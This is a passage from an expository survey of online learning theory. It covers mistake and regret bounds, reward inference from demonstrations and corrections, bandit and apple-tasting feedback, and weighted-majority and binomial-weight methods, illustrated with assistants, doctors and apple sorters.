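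In February 2026, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* still listed finding a regret bound independent of T and polynomial in d as an important open problem. Dewasurendra solved it in August with a weighted vote in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026). By October, there were three faster or tighter results, from Cai and colleagues, Sakaue (*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, 2026), and Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, 2026). The table gives their bounds when the weight vector and each treatment's attribute vector have length at most 1.

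| Result | Bound on total regret | Bound for d = 100 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | about 20.8d | about 2,080 | Not the best possible rate |
| Sakaue | 2²¹√d on average | about 21 million | Randomised, with no polynomial limit on running time |
| Gupta and colleagues | 12.75√d | 127.5 | Later rounds take longer |

No learner can guarantee a total loss below √d, which is 10 for 100 attributes. An adversary can ask about a different attribute in each of the first d rounds and set the sign of its weight by tossing a coin. If every weight is 1/√d in size, a wrong guess adds 2/√d to the loss, so the learner loses 1/√d per round on average, or √d over the d rounds.

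The algorithms of Cai and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues don't keep a version space. They keep one estimate of the weights and move it after each wrong recommendation, in the direction of the difference between the senior doctor's choice and their own. The steps are long in directions about which they have had few corrections and short in directions about which they have had many. (An AI system found the proof for Cai and colleagues, who then checked it.)

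That proof tracks the squared distance between the estimate and the true weights, measured on a scale stretched along the well-explored directions. Each mistake reduces this distance in proportion to the loss it causes, apart from an error term, and the error terms have a finite sum. Stretching the scale also increases the remaining distance, so Cai and colleagues have to stretch cautiously. Gupta and colleagues undo a stretch once the estimate has moved far from its position when they made the stretch, which removes the extra factor of √d.

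Their theorem also limits mistakes in repeated inverse reinforcement learning. Each mistake there satisfies the inequality in step 3 of the ellipsoid proof, with the estimate in place of the centre. The theorem implies that the left-hand sides add up to less than 13d, and each is more than ε, so there are fewer than 13d/ε mistakes. With 100 weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound is 13,000, compared with about 121,000 for the ellipsoid method. With a tolerance of 0.001, the ellipsoid method has the lower bound, about 214,000 compared with 1.3 million.

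Without a tolerance, a finite total shortfall doesn't imply a finite number of mistakes, because the shortfalls could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on forever. Sakaue explicitly makes no claim about the number of mistakes. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves a limit on that number for problems in which the attributes are whole numbers within a fixed range and there is always a single best choice. Some set of weights then scores every right choice above its alternatives by at least a fixed margin. This plays the same role as restricting the apple sorter's cut-offs to a grid.

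The senior doctor doesn't have to be perfect, because Cai and colleagues' proof requires only that the senior doctor's choice be at least as good as the junior doctor's by the senior doctor's own criterion, much as in coactive learning. The regret is then measured against what the senior doctor did, not against the best treatment.

Matching the best treatment is harder. Let D be the total amount by which the senior doctor's choices fall short of the best ones. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) proves that a learner's regret relative to the senior doctor's choices can grow as slowly as √D, but that its regret relative to the best choices must in general include a term as large as D. For example, if a doctor always prescribes the middle of three doses, nobody can tell from this whether the doctor's criterion favours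 the higher or the lower dose.

### Whether behaviour identifies a goal

A long-standing objection to inferring goals from behaviour is that behaviour doesn't determine them. Any behaviour in a single task is optimal for infinitely many rewards, including one that gives every outcome the same value. An assistant that infers the wrong reward might copy the person perfectly in that task and then act badly in the next.

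Amin and colleagues reply that an assistant needs to distinguish only between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some task. They prove that two personal rewards, θ and θ′, lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state. Adding a constant raises the value of every policy equally, so the optimal behaviour stays the same. If the difference varies between states, a task with reward R = −θ′ reveals it, because a person with reward θ′ would be indifferent between all policies, while a person with reward θ would prefer some states to others.

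Comparing a preference with the task reward also shows how strong the preference is. In most work on inverse reinforcement learning, doubling every reward does not change behaviour. Here, a person who values quiet at 0.2 would give it up for a task reward of 0.3, but a person who values it at 0.4 would not.

The equivalence result covers all possible tasks, but an assistant may see only a few of them. If every hotel in town is equally quiet, the assistant will never learn from its bookings what the person thinks of noise, but it can't make a mistake about noise either. If a noisy hotel opens, the assistant may wrongly choose it, and it can then learn about the person's preference from the correction. A mistake bound is possible because not knowing a preference causes no mistakes until a task depends on it. Amin and colleagues also show that if no possible task could cause another mistake,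 the assistant's guess for every weight is within ε of the true value.

### People who choose badly

This reply assumes that the person demonstrates the behaviour that is best under their own reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. The assistant sees only the behaviour, and the paper shows that every reward is consistent with that behaviour when combined with some planner.

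A guest who always books the noisiest hotel may want noise and choose well, want quiet and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and follow a fixed habit. These explanations predict the same bookings in every city, so observing the guest in more tasks doesn't help tell them apart. If the assistant can't rule out any reward, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest possible regret, whatever it does.

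Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations, as Solomonoff's predictor does by giving shorter programs more weight, does not solve this problem. Any complete explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. All three explanations of the hotel guest have versions barely longer than this description. One, for example, defines the reward as 1 for whatever the guest does and 0 for anything else.

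A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about length as a conjecture, and their formal results depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. But there is another argument against relying on simplicity, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and barely affects the length of the description, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

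They conclude that an assistant needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that it can't learn from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The theorems about corrections all assume that a correction is good by the person's own reward. This is weaker than assuming that people act well in general, because recognising a better hotel is easier than finding the best one. But no record of corrections can confirm it. If someone's corrections consistently favoured a reward other than their own, the assistant would learn to satisfy that other reward. The mistake bound would still limit the number of corrections, but it would not limit the harm to the person.

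Most practical methods make the stronger assumption that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much damage an inaccurate model of this kind can do. In their setting, the assistant chooses the weights that make the observed behaviour most likely according to its model.

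The first result is that, when actions are continuous, the squared error in the inferred weights can be more than half of the largest possible error, even if the person's true behaviour is as close as one likes to the model in every state and for every reward, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof uses an imaginary person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions that the assistant observed. Such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

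Their second result excludes such cases. It holds when the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the weights, with curvature at least some constant c. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has started to make a person less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose it. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person and the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate this condition. But in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the weights, with either simulated biases or demonstrations from real people.

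Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that an assistant that knows a person's type of bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from someone who acts perfectly. Someone who always picks the better hotel doesn't show how much better it is, whereas someone who picks it six times out of ten probably has only a slight preference. But Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that learning the bias itself is difficult without prior knowledge, even with demonstrations from many similar tasks.

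Hong and colleagues measure errors in the weights rather than in later performance, because in some environments a small disagreement about rewards causes a large loss. Amin and colleagues limit the features in a way that prevents this, since an error of at most ε/2 in every weight can't cause a loss of more than ε in any task. However, the guarantee for inaccurate models is an average over the demonstrations a person might give, so the assistant can still learn badly wrong weights from an unrepresentative set.

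## Learning from partial feedback about each action

In the problems so far, a learner that makes a mistake usually sees a better choice. An assistant may get less information. The person might say "no" without explaining what they wanted, or show what they wanted without saying whether the assistant's choice was also acceptable. Depending on which part of the correction is missing, the mistake bound can stay the same or rise from about ten to hundreds or even a million.

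### Hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Suppose an assistant files each document in one of five folders, and the person says only whether the folder was right. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) gives the example of an advertiser who chooses an advertisement for each visitor and finds out only whether the visitor clicked on it.

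A plurality vote still gives a mistake bound. If there are K possible actions and every candidate accepts at least one, each mistake removes at least 1/K of the version space, as in Hutter's count for many answers. After M mistakes, at most |H|(1 − 1/K)ᴹ candidates remain, which is no more than |H|e^(−M/K). The target is always among them, so M ≤ K ln|H|. With five folders and 1,024 candidates, the assistant makes at most 34 mistakes, compared with at most 10 if the person pointed to the right folder.

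Some classes force this kind of increase on every learner. Suppose there are ten types of document, and each type could belong in any of the five folders. If the person points to the right folder after a mistake, the assistant makes at most one mistake per type, or 10 in total. If the person says only "wrong", an adversary can make a deterministic assistant try all four wrong folders for each type, for a total of 40 mistakes. An assistant that tries the folders in random order makes 20 mistakes on average.

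Daniely and Halbertal proved that, for any class, hearing only "right" or "wrong" multiplies the smallest deterministic mistake bound by at most 4K ln K, or about 32 for five folders. Their learner extends Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. After a wrong answer, it doesn't know which of the other K − 1 answers was right, so it keeps a separate group of candidates for each possibility. The proof gives each group a weight that depends on its Littlestone dimension:

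1. A group of dimension L has weight K^(2L). At the start, the whole class is one group.
2. For any case, at most one answer leaves a group's dimension unchanged. The group supports that answer. If every answer would lower the dimension, the group supports all of them.
3. If an answer that the group supports turns out to be wrong, the group splits into at most K − 1 groups of dimension L − 1 or less. Together these have less than 1/K of its old weight.
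4. The learner gives the answer that would remove the most weight if it were wrong. Some answer has the support of at least 1/K of the total weight, so each mistake removes at least 1/K × (1 − 1/K) of the total, which is no less than 1/(2K).
5. The total weight never falls below 1, because some group always contains the target. It starts at K^(2L), where L is now the dimension of the whole class, so there are fewer than 2K × 2L ln K = 4KL ln K mistakes.

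*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) credits Auer and Long with a bound of the same order in 1999, though Daniely and Halbertal believed theirs was the first of its kind to cover every class. The paper also cites work by Long and by Geneson showing that, for some classes, a deterministic learner can't avoid a factor of order K log K.

Randomised learners do better. Filmus and colleagues proved that for them the factor is at most of order K, and that some classes require this much. Randomness can therefore reduce the number of mistakes by a factor of order K when the learner is told only "right" or "wrong", whereas under full correction it can at most halve the number.

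### When only one answer gets feedback

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied *apple tasting*, in which the learner gets feedback after only one of its two possible answers. Someone can find out whether an apple is good by eating it, but not by throwing it away. Similarly, a mail filter may get a complaint if it delivers junk, but its user may never notice that it has deleted a message they wanted.

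*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives an example equivalent to this one. Only one of 100 orchards grows good apples, and a taster must eat or discard each apple she is offered. An adversary offers her apples from the first orchard until she eats one. If she discards 99 in a row, the adversary declares that this was the good orchard, and she has made 99 mistakes. If she eats one, it turns out to be bad, so she has made one mistake and ruled out one orchard, and the adversary moves on to the next.

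Whatever she does, the adversary can force 99 mistakes. If someone told her about the apples she discarded, she would make at most one, because she could discard every apple until discarding one turned out to be a mistake.

The logarithmic bound therefore fails for apple tasting, even though there are only two possible answers. Kosoy quotes a lower bound by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long that depends on the numbers of candidates and rounds. For 1,024 candidates and a million rounds, this bound implies that some class forces at least 96 mistakes, whereas full correction limits mistakes to 10.

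### Goals, servers and sensing

Juba and Vempala's *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* uses mistake bounds to study how computers designed by different people can work together. Suppose a laptop has to print a report every day on an unfamiliar printer. The laptop is the *user*, or learner, and the printer is the *server*. The *environment* supplies the reports, and a *referee* decides whether each one has printed correctly. The environment and the referee together define the *goal*.

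The laptop can't see the referee's decisions. Instead it relies on *sensing*, a test that it can carry out on what it observes, such as scanning the printed page. The simplest version of the model has *one-round goals*, in which each round is a complete attempt and has no effect on which task comes next. Sensing then needs two properties:

- It is *safe* if every failure produces a negative result, except possibly one failure after which there are no more.
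- It is *viable* if some strategy in the class always gets positive results with this server, whatever the tasks are.

Juba and Vempala prove that a learner with mistake bound m for a class of strategies can achieve any one-round goal with at most m + 1 failures, provided that sensing is safe and viable for that class. The learner must change its behaviour only after a negative result, but it is easy to make any mistake-bounded learner work this way. The proof turns the communication problem into a prediction problem:

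1. Because sensing is viable, some strategy in the class always gets positive results. This strategy is the target.
2. In each round, the incoming message is the case, and the learner's outgoing message is its answer.
3. If the result is negative, the learner must have sent a different message from the target's, so it has made a mistake.
4. If the result is positive, the learner may still have sent a different message from the target's. But it doesn't change its behaviour, so the round has no effect on later ones.
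5. The learner therefore gets at most m negative results.
6. Because sensing is safe, at most one failure goes undetected. The total is at most m + 1.

Conversely, a user that can achieve every such goal with at most m failures, knowing nothing about the goal except the results of sensing, is also a learner with mistake bound m. To prove this, Juba and Vempala take any target in the class and any sequence of cases, and construct a goal in which the environment supplies those cases and the referee accepts only the target's answers. Sensing reports the referee's decisions. It is safe because it reports every failure, and viable because the target never fails. The user's failures are exactly its mistakes on the sequence, so it makes at most m mistakes.

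An assistant could use a person's reactions as its sensing. Viability then corresponds to realizability, since some strategy in the class has to satisfy the person every time. Safety requires the person to notice the failures. If an assistant pays a bill late every month and the person never notices, the theorem doesn't limit how long this can continue. The assistant doesn't need to copy the target strategy, because a different action that also satisfies the person doesn't count as a mistake.

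Earlier methods for this problem tried every possible strategy in turn and could fail a number of times exponential in the length of the right strategy's description. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan had conjectured that learners could avoid this exponential number of failures for simple strategies and goals. Juba and Vempala confirmed the conjecture for strategies that multiply each of n inputs by a weight and send "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. With b-bit weights, existing learning methods fail on the order of n²(b + log n) times.

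### Passwords and long messages

Some servers force exponentially many failures on any user. Juba and Vempala credit Goldreich and colleagues with the example of a server that requires a password. A 20-bit password has 1,048,576 possible values, and each failed attempt rules out only one. A deterministic user can therefore fail 1,048,575 times, although log₂|H| is 20. If the server revealed the right password after the first failure, the user would fail at most once.

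This is an extreme case of the mistakes caused by hearing only "right" or "wrong", because every possible password is a separate action. Juba and Vempala show more generally that if any of K possible messages could be right in any situation, an adversary can force any user to fail at least K/2 times. Even a user that chooses randomly fails at least K/3 times with probability at least one half.

More detailed feedback can greatly reduce the number of failures. Suppose each incoming message has n bits, and each bit of the correct reply is 1 if the sum of certain incoming bits is odd and 0 if it is even. The user doesn't know which incoming bits determine each reply bit. If sensing shows only whether the whole reply was right, an adversary can force at least (2ⁿ − 1)/2 failures, which is more than half a million for n = 20.

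If sensing also points to one wrong bit in each bad reply, the user fails at most n² times, or 400. The right value of that bit is the opposite of the one the user sent, which gives an equation for which incoming bits count towards it. This equation can't follow from earlier ones, because the user would then have sent the right value. After n such equations, the user knows the rule for that bit, and the reply has n bits.

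### Seeing a good answer without a verdict

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider the opposite kind of partial feedback. After each answer, the learner sees a correct answer but is never told whether its own was also correct. Supervised fine-tuning, a stage in training language models, is similar. The model learns from questions paired with experts' answers, although each question may have millions of other good answers.

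Suppose an assistant chooses a record every evening for someone who is too polite to complain, and the person later puts on a record they like. The assistant can't tell from this whether they liked the record it chose. In the helper-action model, by contrast, the person refuses a bad offer, and in repeated inverse reinforcement learning they demonstrate a choice only after the assistant makes a mistake.

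A learner that follows a single consistent candidate can now keep making mistakes forever. Suppose the person likes only jazz, but the assistant follows a candidate that says they like both jazz and opera. The person plays jazz every evening, which fits this candidate, so the assistant may play opera every evening without being corrected. In ordinary prediction, a learner that followed one of two candidates would make at most one mistake. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, the usual method in fine-tuning, can fail for the same reason. It selects a policy that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible, but on new questions this policy may give any answer that some consistent candidate allows.

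A majority vote has a weak mistake bound of |H| − 1. Joshi and colleagues prove that for some classes of 2d candidates, it makes at least d − 1 mistakes, or 511 with 1,024 candidates. This can happen if, every evening, one record suits every surviving candidate except the target, while another suits every candidate except two. The assistant plays the first record because it has more votes. The person then plays the second, which eliminates only two candidates.

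Joshi and colleagues reduce the bound to log₂|H| by changing the weights of candidates that survive. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight. After the demonstration, it updates each candidate's weight:

- If the candidate rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight becomes 0.
- If the candidate accepts both the demonstrated answer and the learner's answer, its weight stays the same.
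- If the candidate accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

The learner doesn't know whether its answer was a mistake, but it can work out whether it would be one if a given candidate were the target. A surviving candidate's weight is therefore 2ᴹ, where M is the number of mistakes the learner has made if that candidate is the target.

To bound M, Joshi and colleagues show that the total weight never increases. Each update doubles the weight of the candidates that accept the demonstrated answer but not the learner's, and removes all the weight of those that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstrated one. The learner's answer had at least as much support as any other, so the update removes at least as much weight as it adds. The total starts at |H|, and the target's final weight of 2ᴹ can't exceed the total, so 2ᴹ ≤ |H| and M ≤ log₂|H|.

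In the example with 1,024 candidates, the target has weight 4 after two mistakes, while the other survivors still have weight 1. A record that only the target rejects now has less support than a record that two other candidates reject, so the assistant plays the second record, which the person likes.

The bound is the same as for full correction, and it doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or acceptable. An assistant can therefore have a logarithmic bound without being told when its actions are wrong, as long as it sees one acceptable action in every round.

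Offering several answers at once lowers the bound further. If the learner gives k answers and only one has to be acceptable, a similar method makes at most log₂|H| / log₂(k + 1) mistakes. With 1,024 candidates, giving three answers instead of one lowers the bound from 10 mistakes to 5.

The method can also tolerate some bad demonstrations if it reduces the weights of candidates that disagree with a demonstration instead of setting them to zero. With one choice of settings, the learner makes at most twice as many mistakes as the demonstrator, plus 2 log₂|H|. For example, if the person put on ten records they disliked, an assistant with 1,024 candidates would make at most 40 mistakes.

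### Generating new examples

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) applies the same method to a learner that has to produce new examples of an unknown set. Here, a *language* is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all multiples of 4. In each round, the learner outputs a string, and the adversary then reveals a new string from the target language. The learner may not repeat a string the adversary has already revealed. It makes a mistake if its output is outside the target language, but nobody tells it when this happens.

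The learner can avoid mistakes without identifying the language. If the target is either the multiples of 4 or the multiples of 6, the learner can output multiples of 12 forever.

Earlier research on this problem, beginning with Kleinberg and Mullainathan in 2024, asked when the last mistake occurs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the timing of the last mistake can be a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Suppose two languages both contain the numbers from 1 to 100, but one continues with only even numbers and the other with only odd numbers. The adversary reveals the first hundred numbers one by one, and the learner can safely choose from those not yet revealed. In round 101 the learner has to choose between an even and an odd number, and the adversary can make either choice wrong, so the learner makes its only mistake in that round.

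Kleinberg and colleagues apply the method of Joshi and colleagues by treating the list of strings revealed so far as the case. For each candidate language, the acceptable answers are the strings in that language that are not on the list. Listed strings are excluded because the learner could otherwise keep repeating the first string it saw. The adversary's next string then serves as the demonstration, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidate languages.

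No bound that depends only on N can be lower, apart from rounding. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with a class based on a mistake tree. Each new string the learner outputs fits at most one of the two branches at the current node, so the adversary can force a mistake at every level by revealing a string from a branch that the learner's string does not fit.

For a finite class, the method also makes its last mistake as early as any method can guarantee. All the remaining weight supports any string that belongs to every surviving language, so the learner outputs such strings until none are left.

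For an infinite list of languages, these two aims conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues give the i-th language an initial weight of 1/i² and double the number of languages under consideration in each round. If the i-th language is the target, the learner makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes, which means at most 30 for the thousandth language. But for some lists, any learner that matches the best earlier guarantee on the time of the last mistake can be wrong at least i − 1 times, or 999 times for the thousandth language.

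The proof uses languages that share larger and larger sets of strings. Each time the adversary has revealed all of one of these sets, the learner must choose between one language and all the later ones. If it outputs a string from the later languages, the adversary can make the earlier one the target, so the learner has made a mistake too late to meet the guarantee. If it always chooses the earlier language, it makes one mistake for each language before the target.

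### Predicting every possible answer

Kosoy studies a learner that has to predict which answers are possible, even though it sees only one of them in each round. For example, a messaging app might offer a set of emojis that someone could plausibly want to use next. The target is a rule that gives the set of suitable emojis for each conversation, and the person picks one from that set. The app can make two kinds of mistake:

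- An *overconfidence* mistake occurs when the person picks an emoji that the app left out.
- An *underconfidence* mistake occurs when the app includes an emoji that the target rules out.

The app detects the first kind immediately but may never detect the second. In the problem Joshi and colleagues study, the learner has to avoid only something like underconfidence mistakes, since it gives one answer, which must be acceptable. It doesn't have to predict which acceptable answer the person will demonstrate.

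The logarithmic bound no longer holds when the learner must avoid both kinds of mistake. Kosoy proves that any finite class has a mistake bound of |H| − 1 and that some classes force this many mistakes. The example of such a class is equivalent to the 100-orchard example. Discarding an apple corresponds to predicting that two answers are possible, and eating it corresponds to predicting that only one is. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting class in this way without changing the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

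If the number of rounds N is not too large, a learner can guarantee fewer than |H| − 1 mistakes. Kosoy's *Weighted Aggregation Algorithm* increases a candidate's weight whenever the latest prediction would be an underconfidence mistake if that candidate were correct. The algorithm includes an answer in its prediction only if candidates with nearly all of the weight allow it. For a fixed set of possible answers, it makes at most on the order of √(N log|H|) mistakes.

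In ordinary prediction, either there is a fixed mistake bound or an adversary can force a mistake in every round. Kosoy proves that ambiguous prediction has a third possibility when the number of possible answers is finite. The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension*, which uses mistake trees that account for both kinds of mistake, equals the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee.

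| Ambiguous Littlestone dimension | Ordinary Littlestone dimension | Mistakes over N rounds | Apple-tasting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | At most a fixed number | One good orchard among 100 |
| Infinite | Finite | About √N, up to logarithmic factors | One good orchard on an endless list |
| Infinite | Infinite | N | Any combination of good and bad orchards on an endless list |

Randomness can reduce the number of mistakes, but it doesn't change which of the three growth rates applies.

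The endless list with one good orchard shows where the √N comes from. Suppose the taster knows there will be N = 10,000 apples. She can discard the first 99 from each orchard and eat the hundredth. At most 100 orchards can supply a hundredth apple, so she eats at most 100 bad ones. She also discards at most 99 good apples before she finds the right orchard. She therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes in total, and an adversary can force at least 100, by Kosoy's lower bound.

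## When no candidate is exactly right

Suppose the foreman in the packing shed also counts some unusually heavy apples as large, whatever their size. Every cut-off is now sometimes wrong, so the problem is no longer realizable. Even if the best cut-off is wrong on only one apple in a hundred, the halving algorithm removes it at its first error, and the version space eventually becomes empty.

The worker could start again with all the cut-offs whenever this happens. With N candidates, a learner makes at most log₂ N + 1 mistakes before the version space is empty, and by then every candidate has made at least one error. If the best candidate makes *m* errors, the learner therefore restarts at most *m* times and makes at most m(log₂ N + 1) + log₂ N mistakes. For 16 candidates and five errors, the limit is 29. With a million candidates, each error by the best one can lead to 20 mistakes by the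 learner, because restarting discards all the information about the other candidates.

### Comparing the learner with the best expert

A learner that assumes nothing about the right answers has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) therefore compares the learner with a set of experts who face the same rounds.

Each morning, for example, the learner hears several weather forecasters before making its own forecast. An expert can be a person, a fixed rule such as a cut-off, or another learning algorithm.

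Regret here is measured against the best expert, which can be identified only after the last round. A regret bound is useful if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because the learner's error rate then approaches or falls below the best expert's.

### The weighted majority algorithm

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) gradually reduced the influence of experts that were wrong instead of eliminating them. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner predicts the answer whose supporters have the greater total weight. Each time the learner makes a mistake, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

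Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves a bound by following the total weight W:

1. W starts at N, the number of experts.
2. When the learner makes a mistake, the experts that were wrong hold at least half of W. They lose half of their weight, so W falls to at most three-quarters of its previous value.
3. After M mistakes, W is therefore at most N(3/4)ᴹ.
4. If the best expert makes *m* errors, its weight is at least 1/2ᵐ, and W can't be smaller than this.
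5. So 1/2ᵐ ≤ N(3/4)ᴹ. Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log₂ N)/log₂(4/3), or about 2.41(m + log₂ N).

With 16 experts, the best of which makes five errors, the bound is 2.41 × (5 + 4), which rounds down to 21 mistakes. If four of the 16 make at most five errors each, their combined weight is at least 4/2⁵, and the bound falls to 16.

The method lets the apple sorter recover from the wrong correction that defeated the halving algorithm earlier, when the cut-off was 3 but the foreman called an apple of size 4 small. Suppose he then correctly calls apples of sizes 5, 4 and 3 large. If the worker makes a mistake on all four apples, the weights are as follows:

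| Cut-offs | Answers they got wrong | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 3 | 1/8 |

The weighted vote now gives "large" from size 3 upwards, which is correct for every size.

A learner can multiply the weights of mistaken experts by any number β between 0 and 1 instead of by 1/2. Littlestone and Warmuth's general bound is

M ≤ (m log₂(1/β) + log₂ N) / log₂(2/(1 + β)).

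At β = 0, the method becomes the halving algorithm, because a single error reduces an expert's weight to zero. The bound is then log₂ N if *m* is 0, but there is no bound if every expert makes an error. When β is close to 1, each error reduces an expert's weight only slightly, so the learner takes longer to identify good experts. At β = 0.9, the bound is about 2.05*m* + 13.5 log₂ N.

The same proof works for the helper-action model. When a person rejects an offer and does something else, this response contradicts goals with at least half of the total weight. If the assistant halves the weights of these goals instead of removing them, the person rejects at most 2.41(m + log₂|G|) offers, where *m* is the number of rejections that contradict the true goal. The assistant could therefore cope with a person who occasionally refuses a good offer. But if the person refuses good offers in every task,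 *m* and the bound keep growing.

### Why random choices help

The bound can be too weak to be useful. A comment on the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm* gives an example with two experts, one that is right in 59 of 100 rounds and another that always gives the opposite answer. The better expert makes 41 errors, so the bound is 2.41 × (41 + 1), or about 101 mistakes in 100 rounds.

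No deterministic learner can reduce the factor of 2.41 below 2. If one expert always predicts "yes" and another always predicts "no", an adversary who contradicts the learner in every round forces T mistakes in T rounds. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, trace this observation to Cover in 1965.

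Littlestone and Warmuth proved that an adversary can force as many as 2*m* + log₂ *N* mistakes. Suppose there are 16 experts and *m* = 5. In each of the first four rounds, the experts with no errors split evenly, and the adversary contradicts the learner. This leaves one expert with no errors and another whose only error came in the fourth round. These two then disagree in every round while the adversary keeps contradicting the learner. After ten more rounds they have 11 errors between them, so one of them has at most five, and the learner has made 14 mistakes.

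A learner can avoid the factor of two by choosing an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and following its prediction. The adversary has to fix the right answer before it sees the random choice, so when the weights are almost evenly split, the learner is wrong only about half the time, whereas a deterministic learner can be wrong every time.

To bound the expected number of mistakes, let F be the share of the total weight held by experts that are wrong in a given round. The learner makes a mistake with probability F. If it updates the weights in every round, W is multiplied by 1 − (1 − β)F, which is at most e^(−(1−β)F). Over all rounds, the values of F add up to the expected number of mistakes, E[M]. The final weight of the best expert is βᵐ, so

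E[M] ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β).

With β = 1/2, this is about 1.39*m* + 2 ln N, or 12.5 mistakes for 16 experts and *m* = 5. As β approaches 1, the coefficient of *m* falls toward 1, but the ln N term grows. Let ε = 1 − β. For small ε, the regret is at most about ε*m* + (ln N)/ε. Since *m* can't exceed T, choosing ε = √((ln N)/T) gives a regret of at most about 2√(T ln N).

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reduced the bound on regret to √(T ln(N + 1)/2) + ½ log₂(N + 1) by using a more refined way of turning weights into probabilities. For large N and T, no algorithm can improve the constant in the square-root term. With 16 experts, the bound is about 121 over 10,000 rounds and 1,192 over a million, so the bound per round falls from 1.2% to 0.12%. If the learner knows in advance that the best expert will make m errors, its regret is at most √(m ln N) + ½ log₂ N. In the LessWrong example, this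 limits the expected number of mistakes to 47 in 100 rounds.

Filmus and colleagues explain why a factor of two matters. If a randomised learner can guarantee an error rate of 25%, doubling that rate gives 50%, which anyone can achieve by tossing a coin.

Randomness protects against the worst case, but it can reduce accuracy when the experts' errors are independent. If 101 such experts are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, while a randomly chosen expert is right only 60%. A similar objection to adding randomness appears in the LessWrong comment.

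### Binomial weights

If the learner knows that the best expert will make at most k errors, it can still use the halving algorithm by replacing each expert with many variants (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994, *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*). A variant copies the expert except in up to k chosen rounds, when it gives the opposite answer. One variant of the best expert reverses exactly the expert's errors, so it is always right.

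A variant needs to specify only which of the learner's mistakes are also errors by the expert, because the halving algorithm can ignore rounds in which its own prediction is right. The number of variants therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of rounds. With 16 experts and k = 5, suppose the learner made 18 mistakes. There are 12,616 ways to choose at most five of 18 rounds, so there are 201,856 variants. Eighteen mistakes would divide that number by at least 2¹⁸ = 262,144, leaving less than one. Since the perfect variant always survives, the learner can make at most 17 mistakes.

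The learner doesn't have to store the variants. It can use the number of errors an expert has made to calculate how many of that expert's variants survive, and this count becomes the expert's weight. The weights are sums of binomial coefficients, so the method is called *binomial weighting*. An expert loses all of its weight if it has used up its budget of k errors and then makes another in a round when the learner is also wrong.

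The table compares the methods for 16 experts when the best makes five errors.

| Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Halving, starting again when no candidate is left | 29 mistakes |
| Weighted majority, β = 1/2 | 21 mistakes |
| Weighted majority, β = 1/3 | 20 mistakes |
| Binomial weights | 17 mistakes |
| Best possible deterministic method | At least 14 mistakes |
| Randomised weighted majority, β = 1/2 | 12.5 expected mistakes |
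| Refined randomised method, tuned to five errors | 10.7 expected mistakes |

For a fixed k and a large enough number of experts, binomial weights come within one mistake of the best possible deterministic guarantee. The proof uses a game proposed by Ulam, in which one player finds a secret number by asking yes-or-no questions and the other may lie up to k times. Each possible number corresponds to an expert, and each lie to an error by that expert. But "large enough" means on the order of 2 to the power 2ᵏ, which is about four billion experts for k = 5.

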